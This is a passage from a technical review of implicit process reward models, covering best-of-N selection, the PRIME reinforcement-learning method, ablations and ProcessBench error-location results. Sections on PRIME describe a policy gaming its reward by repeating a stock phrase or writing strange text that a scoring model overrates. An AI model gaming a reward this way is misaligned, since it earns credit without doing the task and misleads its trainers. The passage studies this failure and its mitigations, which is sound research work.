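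As in on-policy distillation, the average log-ratio over the reference's own next tokens is never positive. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment on summaries, where the scores of preferred and rejected responses both fell during training while the gap between them widened.

### Why the training data hide the limit

The limit applies to the average over everything the reference might write, but training uses only eight samples per problem, and any particular long solution is very unlikely. A 300-token solution with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token has a probability of e^−90 under the reference. If four of the eight samples are right and each is this unlikely, a scoring model could give each of the four a probability of 0.25. Each would then score 0.05 × (90 − 1.39) = 4.43, which corresponds to a 99% chance of being right in the cross-entropy loss.

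The limit still holds, because the scoring model puts all of its probability on these four texts. Every other right solution that the reference model might write would score far below zero. The model would therefore be useless on a new solution to the same problem, even though the training loss would look excellent.

A network trained on about 33,000 problems won't memorize its data as completely, but partial memorization has the same effect in a weaker form. Eight samples also can't show whether the condition holds, because a few rare texts with enormous ratios can account for most of the average. Xu and colleagues find that estimates of a similar average from limited samples become highly unstable when the penalty is weak. Measuring the loss on new solutions to the training problems would show how much of a low training loss comes from memorization.

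### Choosing among sampled solutions

Yuan and colleagues tested their models mainly by best-of-N selection on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Three language models wrote the candidates, and N was 4, 16 or 64. The PRM scored every step, and a solution's score was its lowest step score. Single samples from the three models were right 9.6%, 44.6% and 63.2% of the time, averaging 39.1%. The table gives the average accuracy over all nine combinations of model and N, and shows how well each scoring model solved the same kind of problem itself.

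| Scoring model | Accuracy after best-of-N selection (%) | Accuracy when solving problems itself (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, own likelihood, no reference | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| Implicit PRM, KTO loss | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy loss | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| Implicit PRM, NCA loss | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Implicit PRM, DPO loss | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| Math-Shepherd, reimplemented on the same data | 47.8 | – |

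The DPO version beat Math-Shepherd by 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 problems. It also narrowly beat the best publicly available PRMs in the comparison, which averaged 49.1%. Even the cross-entropy version did slightly better than Math-Shepherd, with a small fraction of the compute. This is a strong result for a developer who wants a reranker that needs little compute.

This result is weaker evidence of step-level credit. The untuned model's likelihood, with no training on right and wrong answers, accounts for about 60% of the improvement over single samples. The benefit of that training depends on which model generated the candidates. With 64 candidates from Mistral-7B, the weakest of the three models, accuracy was 18.4% using the untuned likelihood and 28.8% using the DPO version. With 64 candidates from Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy was 71.0% using the untuned likelihood and 72.2% using the DPO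 version.

The test also counts only final answers. A PRM could choose well even if its lowest score in every wrong solution fell on a sound step, as long as no step in the right solutions scored that low. Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer without using the steps, did better than the cross-entropy and KTO versions on their own. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores beat both voting and selection alone, and cross-entropy then became the best of the four losses. The scores therefore contain information about the answer that voting lacks, though not necessarily about particular steps.

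More candidates sometimes lowered accuracy. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote the solutions, the cross-entropy version's accuracy fell from 70.6% with four candidates to 67.2% with 64. A larger pool gives the selector more chances to pick a wrong solution that happens to have a high ratio.

### Adding data and step labels

The method works with few labels: the cross-entropy version improved on single samples even when it trained on one solution per problem. Adding solutions per problem generally helped more than adding problems. Removing near-duplicate solutions lowered the DPO version's average from 50.4% to 48.2%. Adding general or programming tasks did not help, which may suggest that the ratio did not learn a general skill of checking arguments, but the evidence is thin because the differences from adding these tasks are within a point.

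Yuan and colleagues then trained the DPO version further on step labels from their Math-Shepherd pipeline, and the average fell slightly to 50.1%. The labels come from the same answer key, and best-of-N might not reflect better step scores even if the training produced them, so the result doesn't establish that the implicit PRM had already learned everything the labels could teach. Yuan and colleagues also warn against concluding that step labels are generally useless, and mention noise in the labels and their choice of training loss as possible reasons for the result.

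### Leaving out the reference

In another experiment, removing the reference model from scoring, training or both changed the average by only a few tenths of a point. The reference was essential in Dense-Path REINFORCE, however, because that method optimized a sum over the whole response. Selection by the lowest-scoring step compares single steps, so extra steps do much less damage.

Their explanation is that the original instruction-tuned model already gives good steps a high probability. Subtracting its log-probability lowers the score of a good step when both models give it a high probability, and raises the score of a bad step when both give it a low probability. They consider this harmful for selection but useful in reinforcement learning, because it keeps training from further reinforcing steps the model already gets right.

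They also argue that dropping the reference is the same as using a uniform one, because a uniform reference's log-probability is a constant that cancels. This is true only for texts of equal length. A uniform reference over 128,000 tokens adds 0.05 × ln(128,000) = 0.59 to the score for every token, so a 30-token step gains almost 12 points more than a 10-token step. Dropping the reference removes this bonus, which can change the ranking of steps of different lengths.

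The proposition about soft values concerns a ratio of two models that both assign proper probabilities. If selection works just as well with the tuned model's log-probability alone, good best-of-N results can't confirm that the proposition is the reason the scores work.

### The fall in solving ability

The last column of the earlier table gives the most informative result about credit. An ideal scoring model, meaning the reference conditioned on success, would solve every problem that the reference can sometimes solve, but the DPO version's accuracy fell from 45.2% to 25.8%. KTO was the only loss that improved the model's problem solving, and it produced the worst PRM.

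The identity implies that the scoring model's chance of solving a problem equals the reference's chance multiplied by the average of exp(score/β) over the reference's right solutions. Over the whole test set, this average is 25.8/45.2 = 0.57 for right solutions, and the corresponding average for wrong solutions is 74.2/54.8 = 1.35. The ideal scoring model would have averages of 2.21 and 0. The exact figures are uncertain because the calculation assumes that both accuracies come from sampling at the models' normal probabilities, but the trained ratio clearly favours wrong solutions on this measure.

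Such a model can still choose well among 64 candidates because a few extreme values can dominate an average of exponentials. Suppose the scoring model gives most right solutions a slightly higher score than most wrong ones, but shifts much of its probability to unusual wrong texts that the reference would generate once in a million attempts. Best-of-N would rarely encounter these texts and would rank ordinary candidates well. The DPO loss allows this because it lowers the probability of the sampled wrong solutions without controlling where that probability goes. It could go to unseen right solutions or to text that is wrong in some way absent from the training data.

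The same texts also affect step scores in ordinary solutions. If the scoring model assigns half of its next-token probability at some position to a strange continuation, the ordinary tokens share the other half. Their log-ratios fall by about 0.69 on average, even if each is a valid continuation. A policy trained on the ratio can also learn to write the strange text, unlike a selector that picks from the reference model's samples.

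### Estimating the soft value from real outcomes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, use the same soft-value formula but replace the learned total with the real outcome. They sampled 15 solutions to each problem and had a model write 16 completions from every step. If a share v of the completions ends in the right answer, the label for the step is:

label = (1/η) × ln(1 − v + v × e^η)

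The constant η plays the same role as 1/β. Small values of η bring the label close to v, which is Math-Shepherd's fractional label. Large values bring it close to 1 whenever at least one completion succeeds, like Math-Shepherd's all-or-nothing label. The table applies the formula to three values of v. The column for η = 20 corresponds to the β of 0.05 in the implicit PRM.

| Successful completions | Fractional label | η = 2 | η = 10 | η = 20 | All-or-nothing label |
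|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 4 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1 |

At η = 20, a step from which only one completion in 16 succeeds gets nearly the same label as one from which half succeed. If an implicit PRM learned totals of 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, up to a constant for the problem, its partial sums would be just as insensitive to the success rate. A step that ruined most continuations would lower the sum only slightly if a few still reached the right answer. The learned totals may be on a different scale, so the comparison is only a guide.

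Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models for the two benchmarks. The best η was 1 or 2 for MATH and 15 for GSM8K, an easier set of grade-school problems. Their main experiments used 2 or 10, depending on which model had written the data. In best-of-N selection, reward models trained on the soft labels beat existing PRMs by about one percentage point on GSM8K and two to three on MATH. Some of the margins were close to the variation between runs. When a small reward model chose among 64 solutions to each MATH problem, accuracy was 41.9% with soft labels, 41.1% with all-or-nothing labels and 40.2% with fractional labels, with standard deviations of about one point over five runs.

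They also used the labels to improve a policy, by fine-tuning it on the highest-scoring of 16 responses to each question. Accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 32.5% for a model based on Mistral-7B, compared with 31.5% using all-or-nothing labels. These modest gains suggest that the choice of averaging formula matters less than having real outcomes to average. Producing the labels requires sampling completions from every step, which the implicit PRM was designed to avoid.

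### Selecting the actions of agents

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared an implicit PRM with an explicit reward model on agents, language models that act in an environment over many steps. The tasks included online shopping, simulated housework, text games and software tool use. The explicit model learned the value of each state from a tree search, while the implicit one learned from 16 complete attempts at each task. Both trained on three of the nine tasks and chose the best of five attempts on all nine.

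The agent scored 52.7 on average without selection, 54.7 with the implicit model and 61.5 with the explicit one. The implicit model lowered the score from 48.5 to 35.4 on simulated science experiments, one of the training tasks. It worked better with an agent that had first been fine-tuned on expert demonstrations from the three training tasks, raising the score on all three and matching the explicit model on housework at 94.8.

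Xia and colleagues trained the ratio to equal the share of a task that the agent had completed, a number between 0 and 1. Because of the normalization limit, no scoring model can meet this target on every attempt if the reference is the model that made the attempts. Every score would have to be zero or higher, so exp(score/β) would never be below 1, and its average could equal 1 only if no attempt made any progress. Subtracting a constant for each task would remove the conflict. This mismatch may explain part of the gap to the explicit model, which outputs a number directly and so avoids the constraint. The explicit model also had the advantage of values from a tree search.

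On one set of planning puzzles, the explicit model kept improving as the number of candidates increased, while the implicit model eventually got worse. The same had happened to the cross-entropy version with solutions from Llama-3.1-70B.

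## Using the ratio as a reward during reinforcement learning

A policy trained with a log-ratio reward can learn to write strange text that the scoring model overrates. To counter this, PRIME (*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*; Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) retrains the scoring model in every round on the policy's newest solutions. Cui, Yuan and colleagues used it to train Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, a seven-billion-parameter model for competition mathematics and programming.

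### One round of PRIME

Training begins with three copies of one SFT model: the policy, the scoring model and the reference, which stays frozen. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks them. A mathematics solution earns an outcome reward o of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if not. A programming solution earns the share of test cases it passes.
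3. A filter drops problems that are too easy or too hard. The code release, *PRIME* (2025), keeps those the policy solves in 20% to 80% of attempts, which for mathematics means one, two or three right solutions out of four.
4. Each token gets a log-ratio reward with β = 0.05.
5. The scoring model learns from the new labels. Its loss is the cross-entropy of the implicit PRM.
6. Each token gets an advantage, the number that multiplies its gradient.
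7. The policy takes a step with the loss of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one round can change a token's probability.

The advantage in step 6 is:

advantage(token t) = sum, from token t to the end, of [reward(token) − b] + [o − average o of the other three solutions]

Here b is the average token reward in the other three solutions. The second bracket is ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO). PRIME adds the first sum to it. PRIME does not penalize the policy for moving away from the SFT model.

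The rewards in step 4 come from the scoring model before its update in step 5. Cui and colleagues tried scoring the solutions again after the update. The updated model separated right from wrong solutions more accurately, but the policy's rewards in training hardly changed. In the first round the scoring model and the reference are identical, so every token scores zero and only the answer check affects the policy.

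### A short solution in one round

Suppose the policy answers the egg problem with "12 × 5 = 60", "5 × 12 = 60", "12 × 5 = 65" and "12 + 5 = 17". Two of the four are right, so the problem passes the filter. The table shows the third solution, using the invented log-ratios from the earlier multiplication example. Suppose the other three solutions average 0.0175, 0.0050 and −0.0150 per token after multiplication by β, so b = 0.0025. The outcome part is 0 − 2/3 = −0.667 for every token in the third solution.

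| Token | Log-ratio | Reward minus b | Sum to the end | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.41 | 0.018 | −0.064 | −0.730 |
| × | 0.47 | 0.021 | −0.081 | −0.748 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.007 | −0.102 | −0.769 |
| = | 0.00 | −0.003 | −0.109 | −0.776 |
| 65 | −2.08 | −0.106 | −0.106 | −0.773 |

The log-ratio penalizes only "65", but the update discourages the correct "12" 94% as strongly, because the outcome part dominates and summing the rewards also applies the penalty for "65" to the tokens before it. In longer solutions, the dense part can outweigh the outcome part because it accumulates over tokens. For example, an average log-ratio of 0.05 over 500 tokens adds 1.25.

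The baseline b can also reward padding. PRIME subtracts it once for every remaining token, so the dense part at the first token equals the solution's length times the difference between its average token reward and that of the others. When b is negative, as it tends to be for text that the reference would write, each added token on which the two models agree has a reward of zero but still gives the solution a small bonus. In *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that pooling all token rewards into one group biases the advantages. Their method, SPRO, compares solutions position by position.

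### How whole-solution labels produce token credit

Each update to the scoring model gives every token in a solution the same gradient weight. The total for "12 × 5 = 65" is −0.051, which the loss converts to a 48.7% chance of being right, so the gradient lowers the log-probability of each of its five tokens with a weight of 0.05 × 0.487 = 0.0244. The total for "12 × 5 = 60" is 0.088, so the gradient raises the log-probability of each token with a weight of 0.0239. The two updates almost cancel on the shared text "12 × 5 =", leaving an increase for "60" and a decrease for "65".

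The log-probability ratio can turn a label for the whole solution into credit for individual tokens. This credit is exact only where correct and incorrect solutions share their wording. Long solutions diverge early, and after that the credit depends on how well the network generalizes between similar passages.

Ordinary outcome training produces the same cancellation in the policy. In the example, the outcome advantages on "12 × 5 =" are +0.667 and −0.667, so they cancel. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves a general version for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each solution's outcome with the average of its group. It shows that GRPO is equivalent to training with process rewards in which a shared beginning earns the average outcome of the solutions that start with it. Token rewards from a second model therefore help only if they improve on the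 credit that outcome training already assigns.

### Why the scoring model keeps learning

Suppose a frozen scoring model slightly overrates a ten-token stock phrase, such as a promise to check the result, giving it a log-ratio of 0.4 per token. If the token reward has a weight of 0.05 and a right answer earns 1, each use of the phrase earns 0.05 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.2, and five uses earn as much as a right answer. The policy learns to repeat the phrase, and because the scoring model is frozen, later labels don't lower the phrase's score.

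*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* attributes this kind of exploitation to summing imperfect step rewards, which lets a policy collect spuriously high scores. To address this, *Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum with a minimum. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's reward as its return, and later steps contribute nothing. The paper also calls for repeatedly retraining the process reward model so that it adapts to what the policy writes.

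Retraining gives the scoring model solutions full of a high-scoring phrase, each labeled by whether its answer is correct. If these solutions are often wrong, the phrase's score falls. If the phrase is equally common in right and wrong solutions, their effects on its score cancel and the score stays high. Retraining therefore corrects only the scoring errors that show up in the answer labels.

To test the effect of online updates, Cui and colleagues prepared a second scoring model, EurusPRM, by training the SFT model on 500,000 extra solutions from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They measured each scoring model's accuracy as how often it gave a right solution a higher total than a wrong one. EurusPRM's accuracy started high and fell as the policy changed if the model was frozen, but it rose with online updates, and the policy did better. The best policy came from using a scoring model that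 started as a copy of the SFT model and was trained only on the policy's own solutions. Cui and colleagues suspect that starting the policy and the scoring model from the same checkpoint reduces the mismatch between them.

A frozen copy of the SFT model would give every token a reward of zero, so the run with outcome rewards alone also serves as the frozen control for that version. The decline of EurusPRM is good evidence that a frozen scoring model becomes less accurate during training. But the decline was measured on total scores for whole solutions, so it doesn't show whether either model's token scores became more or less accurate.

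Online updating can also fail. Gao and colleagues used a different scoring model, which learns to predict success from every partial solution, and trained it online alongside Llama-3.2-1B. With plain updates, its accuracy soon fell towards chance, and the policy did worse than with a frozen scoring model. Updating helped once they adjusted the loss for how many solutions to each problem were right. PRIME's difficulty filter partly serves the same purpose, although Gao and colleagues had also kept only problems with both right and wrong solutions.

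### Eurus-2 and its results

Cui and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base and fine-tuned it on about 230,000 solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and biomedicine. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote these solutions in a fixed format where each step names its action, such as ASSESS, ADVANCE or VERIFY. For reinforcement learning, they assembled 457,000 mathematics problems and 27,000 programming problems. They left out proofs, because a program can't easily check them, and used other strong models to remove problems that had no solution or a doubtful answer. The full run lasted 592 rounds and used about 150,000 problems.

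The table gives accuracy in percent on seven benchmarks. Outcome-only training is RLOO with the same answer check.

| Benchmark | SFT model | Outcome only, 240 rounds | PRIME, 240 rounds | PRIME, 592 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 | 42.1 |
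| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 28.6 |
| Average | 28.8 | 38.1 | 41.0 | 43.9 |

The final model gained 15.1 percentage points over the SFT model, and an average of 16.7 points on the five mathematics benchmarks alone. Cui and colleagues led with the second figure in the blog post announcing the method. Both figures appear in the first version of the paper, from February 2025, and in the September 2025 revision, which adds timings, longer runs and several comparisons. According to the abstract of both versions, the model outperforms Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks, but its scores are higher on only six. On MATH-500 it scores 79.2%, compared with 79.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

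Most of the gain came from ordinary outcome training. After 240 rounds, the outcome-only run had raised the SFT model's average by 9.3 points, and PRIME had raised it by 12.2. The dense reward therefore accounts for 2.9 points, about a quarter of the improvement at that point. (Cui and colleagues report an outcome-only average of 36.9, which would make the difference 4.1, but the seven scores average 38.1.) Another 352 rounds of PRIME added 2.9 more points, but the table has no outcome-only run of that length.

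A single checkpoint is also an unreliable basis for comparison. PRIME's average was 36.8 after 80 rounds, 36.5 after 160 and 41.0 after 240. The AIME has 30 problems, so a score of 20.0% means six solved. The revised paper reduces this noise by sampling 16 answers per problem, and PRIME then led the outcome-only run by 1.9 points on the AIME and 5.4 on the AMC. In separate runs, it still led by 3.7% when training ran for 800 rounds and by about 4.4% when the policy generated 16 solutions per problem.

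PRIME's clearest benefit is faster training. It reached the outcome-only run's training reward in 40% as many rounds. Each round took 680 seconds instead of 531 because of the extra work on the scoring model, so PRIME needed about half the total time.

The dense reward also helped three other algorithms. These averages are over the same seven benchmarks after 240 rounds.

| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
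|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

An improvement in all four cases is better evidence than any one of them, since each difference is only 1.7 to 3.6 points.

### Reward or baseline

The ablation that bears most directly on credit concerns how training uses the scoring model. The sum of token rewards up to some point in a solution, written v here, estimates how promising the solution looks so far. It can therefore replace the value model that PPO trains to predict the outcome from a partial solution, which serves as a baseline. Cui and colleagues compared the options without discounting:

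| Use of the scoring model | Advantage of token t | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (REINFORCE) | o | 36.0 |
| None, ordinary value model as baseline (PPO) | o − V(before t) | 35.8 |
| As a baseline | o − v(before t) | 36.6 |
| As a reward (REINFORCE with PRIME) | o + v(end) − v(before t) | 37.8 |

They conclude that the scoring model works better as a reward than as a value model. The formulas suggest a more specific reading, since the last two rows differ only by v(end), the total score of the finished solution, which is the same for every token in it. Both rows have the same token-level part, −v(before t), which acts as a baseline because it depends only on earlier text.

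On average, then, the dense reward in the last row moves the policy in the same direction as a second outcome reward equal to the scoring model's total. The baseline row, which has the token-level part without that total, gained only 0.6 points over plain REINFORCE. Adding the total, a single number per solution, produced the extra 1.2 points. PPO's clipping makes the equivalence approximate, and the per-token baseline in the RLOO version adds the length effect described earlier.

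Cui and colleagues attribute PRIME's speed to reward shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if every finished solution has the same state value. In PRIME the state value is v, and v(end) differs between solutions, so PRIME as used optimizes a different objective, the success rate plus the average total score. Subtracting v(end) at the end of each solution would correct this and give the baseline row.

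The scoring model's total reward for a solution could still help a policy that already gets an answer check. The check gives 1 to both careful and lucky solutions, whereas the total varies among right solutions and reflects what distinguished right from wrong solutions on thousands of other problems. The total may be higher for methods that usually work, but it may equally be higher for any phrasing that happened to accompany success.

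A comparison with training on the total as a single reward at the end of each solution would separate these effects from token-level credit. Li, Vu and colleagues ran that comparison for Dense-Path REINFORCE, but the PRIME experiments do not include it.

### Changing the scoring model and the reference

Several other ablations varied the quality of the scoring model with little effect on the policy. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the policy, scoring models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average accuracies of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%. Replacing cross-entropy with the DPO loss gave 32.4% instead of 32.3% after 96 steps. If accurate token credit were driving the gains, one might expect a stronger scoring model to produce a stronger policy. The ranges are narrow, though, and the larger model may have needed more updates.

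Cui and colleagues also replaced the frozen SFT reference with the current policy and got similar training rewards. Using the policy saves a forward pass through a separate model, while keeping the SFT model makes it possible to penalize the policy for drifting from it. When the policy is the reference, a token's reward shrinks as the policy learns to write it, as in on-policy distillation. This doesn't happen with the SFT model as the reference.

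Gao and colleagues found a larger difference with their own scoring model and a training method that also updates likely tokens the policy did not pick. For Qwen3-0.6B, average accuracy was 16.7% with the current policy as the reference and 15.2% with the SFT model as the reference. For Llama-3.2-1B, the corresponding figures were 4.8% and 3.8%. They argue that a fixed reference becomes a poor match for the text the policy now generates, which makes the scoring model's updates noisy.

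PRIME has been compared with VinePPO, which samples extra continuations from points inside a solution and uses their average result as the value of each point. This is much closer to the definition of credit in Zhang's survey than PRIME's token scores are. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on problems from the MATH benchmark, VinePPO reached 18.4% accuracy in 13.9 hours and PRIME reached 18.8% in 1.2 hours. PRIME was much faster, but the similar accuracies don't establish that its token scores match VinePPO's estimates, because both runs also learned from the answer check.

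PRIME also works without supervised fine-tuning. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, it overtook the instruction-tuned version of that model within 32 steps, but progress levelled off at about 50 steps, possibly because the responses became less diverse. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, PRIME raised the average on five mathematics benchmarks from 48.9% to 52.0% in 330 steps. Token-level credit should matter most for long solutions, but neither experiment includes a run with only outcome rewards under identical conditions.

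### Later comparisons

Other researchers have since used PRIME as a baseline and found a smaller advantage over outcome-only training. Gao and colleagues ran both methods on four base models, using Eurus-2's training data and four solutions per problem. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with eight samples per problem.

| Base model | After SFT | GRPO, answer check only | PRIME | SPRO |
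|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 8.6 |

PRIME scored 0.7 and 0.9 points higher than GRPO on the Qwen models and 0.3 and 0.6 points lower on the Llama models. On Llama-3.2-3B it ended slightly below the SFT model. These are single runs that trained only a small set of added weights, so differences this small may be noise. The Llama models also solve few problems, so the scoring model has few correct solutions to learn from. In another run, adding an implicit PRM's rewards to GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B lowered the average from 14.5% with the answer check alone to 13.3%. That run used a different advantage formula from PRIME's, so the way training combines the two rewards may matter as much as the scores.

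SPRO has no separate scoring model. Its ratio divides the policy's probability for a token by the SFT model's, so a token gets a larger reward the more training has raised its probability. Outcome labels affect this reward only indirectly, through updates to the policy. SPRO beat PRIME on three of the four models here. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues report test accuracy 7.2% above PRIME and 12.9% above GRPO, which implies that PRIME beat GRPO there by between 5% and 6%. If SPRO can match PRIME without training a scoring model on labels, PRIME's final accuracy isn't good evidence of what its scoring model learned about individual steps.

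For agents that act over many turns, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) reports 81.5 for PRIME against 80.1 for GRPO on one measure and 91.3 against 89.3 on another. Both differences are within the reported variation of the GRPO results. According to the same paper, PRIME suits only tasks with right-or-wrong outcomes, although Eurus-2's programming reward was a fraction, not simply right or wrong.

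Work in 2026 has mostly tried to improve on PRIME. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, learn token rewards from expert solutions instead of outcome labels, and report better results than PRIME with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. They argue that PRIME's reward formula holds only under strict assumptions about the reward and the policy being trained. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) applies implicit rewards to conversations such as mathematics tutoring, and warns that token-level implicit rewards fit their training data well but often generalize poorly.

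### What the answer check hides

It is hard to judge the token rewards from the policy's final accuracy, because the policy also learns from the answer check. Even if the scoring model's token rewards were pure noise, the policy would still finish well ahead of the SFT model, as the outcome-only runs did. Small errors in the dense reward would slow learning without causing a visible failure. Only the margin over an equally long outcome-only run measures the dense reward's effect, and in the published comparisons that margin ranges from about −0.6 to 4 points.

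Even a reliable margin would not show that the scoring model rewards sound reasoning, which the phrase "process reward" implies. The scoring model gets its labels from the same answer check that rewards the policy, so it can raise accuracy by recognizing solutions that are likely to end correctly, whichever tokens it credits. A solution that reaches the right number through two cancelling errors counts as correct in the policy's reward, the scoring model's labels and the benchmark.

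Gao and colleagues measured token credit directly, using their own scoring model and the Qwen3-0.6B policy. At a random point in each solution, they took the five most probable next tokens, had the policy write one continuation from each, and compared each token's score with the result. The correlation over 2,500 branches was 0.02. A low correlation was to be expected, because one continuation per branch is a very noisy test and a single token rarely decides a long solution. Training on these scores still raised the policy's accuracy slightly, so a policy can benefit from a signal that is almost useless for judging any one token.

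## Does the score find the faulty step?

Gao and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.02 for single tokens, but users of a process reward model usually want to find the step where a solution first goes wrong. An implicit PRM learns only from labels for whole solutions, so its training includes no direct check of step scores.

### One total, many splits

Because the loss depends only on a solution's total, very different token scores can fit the same labels.

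The table compares two invented scoring models, A and B, that share a reference model, on the wrong solution "12 × 5 = 65". It gives each model's probability for each token and the resulting log-ratio.

| Token | Reference | Model A | Log-ratio, A | Model B | Log-ratio, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.05 | −2.08 |
| × | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
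| = | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 65 | 0.08 | 0.01 | −2.08 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Total | | | −1.02 | | −1.02 |

A and B have equal totals, so they have the same loss. But A penalizes the wrong number, "65", while B rewards it and penalizes the harmless "12".

Other solutions to the problem can separate the two models. If the training data contain "12 × 5 = 60" labeled "right", B fits badly, because after its penalty for "12" the total can't rise above −0.70. But if the only right solution in the data is "5 × 12 = 60", B fits at least as well as A, and can fit better, because the probability B takes from "12" can go to "5", which raises the total of the right solution. B has then learned that solutions starting with "5" are right, which is true in the training data.

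Long solutions diverge early, so direct contrasts like "60" against "65" are rare in real training data. Gao and colleagues conclude that the learned scores may reflect formatting or other features that happened to accompany success. Checking this requires a test with known error locations.

### How ProcessBench scores a model

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics mark the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions, or mark the solution as fully correct. Twelve open models wrote the solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Models break their text into paragraphs in different ways, so another language model first divided every solution into paragraphs of about one logical step. Three annotators, out of at most five, had to agree on a label, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of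 solutions on which the annotators could not agree.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of faulty solutions in which the model picks the first wrong step, and the share of correct solutions that it marks as correct. Math-Shepherd's PRM found the error in 32.4% of faulty GSM8K solutions and marked 91.7% of correct ones as correct, for an F1 of 47.9. A model that marks every solution as correct scores zero. Random guessing on seven-step solutions would score about 15, even with the best ratio of "correct" to "faulty" verdicts.

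Zheng and colleagues object to judging process reward models by best-of-N selection because it doesn't examine individual steps and its results depend heavily on the model that writes the candidate solutions.

### A test in two formats

Gao and colleagues used both tests. They fine-tuned four base models on the Eurus-2 demonstrations, where each step starts with a tag for its action. Each fine-tuned model wrote five solutions to every problem. When a problem had both right and wrong solutions, they kept one of each to train the scoring models.

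For best-of-N, the same fine-tuned model wrote the candidates, so the scoring models were scoring text in the format they were trained on. The ProcessBench solutions have no tags and come from other models.

The comparison includes an implicit PRM trained with the cross-entropy loss, a log-ratio trained with the DPO loss, and the endogenous reward of the fine-tuned model. It also includes Q-RM, an explicit reward model that computes token scores with a separate output layer, and IPVRM, which Gao and colleagues propose as a repair. Best-of-N accuracy is averaged over two benchmarks and pools of 4, 16 and 64 candidates.

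| Scoring method | Best-of-N, Qwen3-0.6B (%) | ProcessBench F1, Qwen3-0.6B | Best-of-N, Qwen3-8B (%) | ProcessBench F1, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM | 25.1 | 25.4 | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| DPO loss | 26.3 | 27.8 | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| Endogenous reward | 21.2 | 30.6 | 40.5 | 30.8 |
| Q-RM | 27.1 | 38.2 | 47.3 | 45.3 |
| IPVRM | 28.1 | 39.1 | 46.8 | 45.6 |

On the small model, the implicit PRM trails IPVRM by 3 points in best-of-N and by 13.7 points in finding errors. It is worse at finding errors than even the endogenous reward, which uses no answer labels, although it is better at choosing among its own model's solutions. The best-of-N test alone would therefore have given little indication of how poorly the implicit PRM finds errors.

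Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to training on whole-solution totals, which lets a scoring model rely on the structure of the tagged solutions. Q-RM's results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) classes both Q-RM and the implicit PRM as methods that add up or average step scores into one score per solution. Q-RM can therefore also split a total in many ways, yet it scores 12.8 points higher on the small model. Q-RM's separate output layer may help, since its scores don't have to be ratios of probabilities that add up to 1.

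### Why the gap narrows in the larger model

On Qwen3-8B, the implicit PRM is only 3.4 points behind IPVRM. One plausible reason is that the labels allow many ways of splitting the score across tokens, and the network learns one that suits what it already knows. A model that is good at mathematics may most easily separate right from wrong solutions by their calculations, while a weak one may have to use the layout. If so, using larger models would partly solve the problem without any change to the loss.

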